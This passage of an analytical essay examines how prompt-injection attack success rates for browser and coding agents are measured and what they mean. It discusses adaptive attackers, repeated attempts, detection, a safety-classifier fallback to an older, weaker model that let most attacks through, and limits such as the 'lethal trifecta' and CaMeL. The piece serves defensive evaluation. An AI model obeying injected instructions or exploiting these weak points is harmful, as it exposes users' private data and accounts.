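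The rows come from different tests, so the drop from 11.2% to zero in the last column doesn't show how much the risk fell. For example, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 had a rate of 1.4% in that month's test. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that against the stronger attacks of the 2026 test, the same safeguards only lowered the rate from 17.6% for the model alone to 16.7%.

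By then the older test was no longer useful, because Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 all had a 0% attack success rate on it without extra safeguards, and Anthropic retired it. It is easy to read too much into a 0% result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* responded to one across 129 browser scenarios, but the stronger attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time against Opus 5 without safeguards.

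No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with safeguards in 1,100 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.3% by the rule of three. But the testers made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and attempts in the same scenario tend to have the same result. Counting each scenario once raises the limit to about 2.7%. Even that limit applies only to attacks like those tested, and a new kind of attack could succeed much more often.

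OpenAI and Google have published fewer figures that a customer could compare with these. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 gave results on prompt injection benchmarks but didn't separate browser use from other work or show the effect of repeated attempts. Google's report on Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute rates.

The best benchmark for comparing models from different companies comes from the security firm Gray Swan. It uses a fixed set of 1,804 attacks and covers coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen, but not browser use specifically. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports a 1.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against that model. The chance was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

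The test conditions differed between models. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, but with classifiers that pass some requests to an older model. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other companies' models in their publicly available form, with any protections that includes.

### The same models against a stronger attacker

Anthropic's coding tests show more clearly how the attack success rate depends on the attacker. Gray Swan built an automated attacker that learns from its attempts, then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Both were trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, and both had 200 attempts at each. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with the number of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded in parentheses. All the tested models could reason before acting.

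| | Earlier attacker, model alone | Stronger attacker, model alone | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.5% (36) | 15.8% (35) |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% (27) | 90.9% (40) | 18.2% (40) |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31) | 56.9% (38) | 12.8% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% (31) | 86.9% (40) | 34.1% (39) |

The stronger attacker changed the ranking as well as the rates. Opus 5 was the second most resistant of these models against the earlier attacker and the least resistant against the stronger one. A customer who chose between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 on the earlier results could have picked the model that was less resistant to the stronger attacker.

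Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive and doesn't consider it a forecast of real attacks, because outsiders usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent and repeated attempts make detection more likely. These are fair reasons, but an attacker can buy a subscription to the same product and practise on it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in 12 published defenses against prompt injection and related attacks. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Those papers had tested their defenses mainly against existing attacks. Anthropic cites the study as a reason not to rely on fixed collections of attacks.

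### Why a budget can't absorb an attack

The published rates estimate how often an attack succeeds once the agent has encountered it, whereas an error budget limits failures as a share of all requests. To convert one into the other, a team needs to know how often attacks occur, which is up to the attackers.

Suppose an email agent handles 1,000,000 requests a month with a 99.9% success target, so its error budget permits 1,000 failures. In an ordinary month, 100 of the emails contain an injection and 1% of those work, so one agent is hijacked. Then, with no change to the product, someone finds a message that works half the time and sends it to 1,000 users, hijacking 500 agents. If the service has few other failures, it still meets its target, although 500 people may have lost private correspondence. If the attacker sends the message to 100,000 users instead, it hijacks 50,000 agents, which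 is 50 times the budget.

Repeated attempts help an attacker even when the message is weak, just as they help a persistent agent get past a restriction. If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance that at least one works. If better training cuts the rate to 0.1%, 100 attempts give only a 9.5% chance, but 1,000 attempts again give 63%. After a tenfold improvement in the model, the attacker therefore needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, which may not be much of a deterrent if each attempt only requires sending an email.

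Real attempts aren't independent, so this calculation overstates the effect of persistence against a typical target. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark:

| Attempts | Measured chance of at least one success | Predicted if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
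| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

This 63% matches the one above only by coincidence. The measured figure rises more slowly because some targets resist nearly every attempt while others are compromised quickly.

In the September browser test, Fable 5.1 without safeguards failed in 29 of 1,100 attempts, and all 29 were in ten of the 110 scenarios. If the attempts had been independent, about 26 scenarios would have failed at least once. The overall failure rate of 2.64% is an average of 100 scenarios in which the attacks never worked and ten in which they worked 29% of the time. An ordinary user meets these scenarios at random, but an attacker can look for the weak ones and ignore the rest.

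Detection can limit repetition. Suppose each attempt works with probability p, and the provider notices each failed attempt with probability d and then shuts the attacker out. The chance that the attacker succeeds before that happens is:

p ÷ [p + (1 − p)d]

If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and a 20% chance of being detected, the attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding before detection stops them, however many attempts they had planned. If they have already found a message that works half the time, the chance is 83%. Monitoring is therefore much more useful while an attacker is still searching for such a message than afterwards, and it can't help if the search happens where the provider doesn't see it.

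None of this would appear in an ordinary reliability score. Rabanser and colleagues' twelve metrics, for example, cover faults and rewordings but not deliberate attacks.

### When one safeguard weakens another

Most of Fable 5.1's 29 failures in the browser test involved a different safeguard. Anthropic runs classifiers that look for dangerous requests about hacking or biology. When one blocks Fable 5.1 from answering, the software can pass the request to an older model. This happened in about 16% of attempts, which produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in roughly 12% of attempts with a switch and 0.9% of those without one. Twenty of the 21 succeeded against Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over when a request looks like hacking.

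The attacks that trigger a switch may also be harder to resist, so the change of model may not explain all of the difference. The switch made no visible difference in the Gray Swan benchmark, but in the coding test with the stronger attacker, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The only attack that got past the full browser safeguards, in a run with Fable 5, also followed a switch.

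A failure-mode analysis that examines each part separately would probably miss this, because the classifier worked as intended and the older model was no weaker than before. The worksheet needs a row for the combination, with text that looks like a hacking request as the cause and a less resistant model as the effect. Anthropic says it is working on the interactions between its classifiers.

### Limiting what a successful attack can do

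A team that can't put a reliable limit on how often attacks succeed can still limit the harm they do. The same severity-first approach would have protected Replit's customer. An injection can steal data only if the agent can see private data, read text that a stranger could have written, and act on the outside world. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and removing any one of the three abilities blocks the theft.

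| Ability removed | Example | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing private data | The agent browses without the user's logins | Help with email, documents and accounts |
| Reading strangers' text | The agent opens only pages that the company writes itself | The open web and incoming mail |
| Acting on the outside world | The agent prepares a reply but can't send it | Tasks that finish without the user |

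These separations are easy to get wrong. A company's own website may include customer reviews, which strangers write. Opening a web address can send information to whoever runs the site, so an agent that can visit any address can still act. An attack can also do harm without sending information anywhere. The "mailbox hygiene" attack required only permission to delete.

Some of Anthropic's controls are partial limits of this kind. In the pilot, users could grant or withdraw access to individual sites, and Claude asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked whole categories of sites, such as financial services, so the agent couldn't move money on a bank's website even if it tried to follow instructions in an attacker's email. Companies can now restrict the extension to approved domains.

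A more ambitious design separates planning from reading. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system in which one model sees the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, extracts details such as a date or an address from untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and refuses any action that breaks a rule about where that data may go. An instruction hidden in an email can still change the contents of a summary, but it can't add a step to the program.

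The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. It completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, while an undefended agent completed 84%. A drop of seven percentage points seems reasonable for handling email. The loss would probably be larger in a browser, where an agent often can't choose its next click until it has read the page. If the plan has to depend on what strangers have written, planning and reading are no longer fully separate.

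A limit for each user may also be too weak, because an attacker can reuse a message that works. If each agent may spend up to $50 without approval, an attack that hijacks 100,000 agents could still cost users $5 million. The team therefore also needs a limit across all users, enforced by software that doesn't read the page. For example, if the software halts purchases from any new seller after 200 similar orders, the loss is at most $10,000 per seller.

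Anthropic has moved away from asking users to confirm each action. It didn't recommend autonomous mode in August 2025 (Willison, 2025), but the general release approves actions automatically if a classifier classifies them as safe and in line with the request. The classifier may well be the better control, since tired reviewers rarely notice dangerous commands. But it still blocks only some attacks some of the time, and it doesn't limit the damage when it fails.

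### Whether a low rate is worth having

Anthropic treats lower rates as progress. According to its July 2026 report on Opus 5, the model's largest gains in agent safety were in robustness to prompt injection. Anthropic's Boris Cherny found this more exciting than the model's other scores. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet".

Measuring the attack success rate can help a team catch a regression before release, if it runs the same attacks on two versions with the same safeguards. The team can also add each newly discovered attack to its test set, much as Anthropic adds them to the collection it uses for training. Lowering the rate stops some careless attackers and makes the rest work harder.

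Comparisons between the models need the same statistical care as any other regression test. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 10 browser scenarios against Fable 5.1, 7 against Opus 5 and 18 against Fable 5. The gap between 10 and 7 could easily be chance, and even the gap between 10 and 18 is not statistically significant by the usual standard if the two sets of results are treated as independent samples. The coding test is also hard to interpret, because about five weeks after Cherny's post, Anthropic reported that a stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 5 on 91% of attempts.

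In August 2025, Willison called the pilot's 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without completely reliable protection. That December, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection might never be fully solved. If it never is, a company that waits for completely reliable protection will never release a browser agent that can use private accounts.

That standard would also rule out human assistants, since people fall for fraudulent emails. But a trick that fools one human assistant won't fool most of the others, whereas a popular agent runs the same model in every inbox, so the same attack can work on many users. Anthropic makes this point too, noting that an attacker who sends one email to a thousand inboxes doesn't need to choose a victim.

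Willison's objection therefore seems right about permissions, even though the measured rates have fallen a lot since he made it. A company can reasonably use those rates to choose between two models for the same job, but whether an agent that reads strangers' emails may also permanently delete the user's mail should depend on what one successful attack could do.
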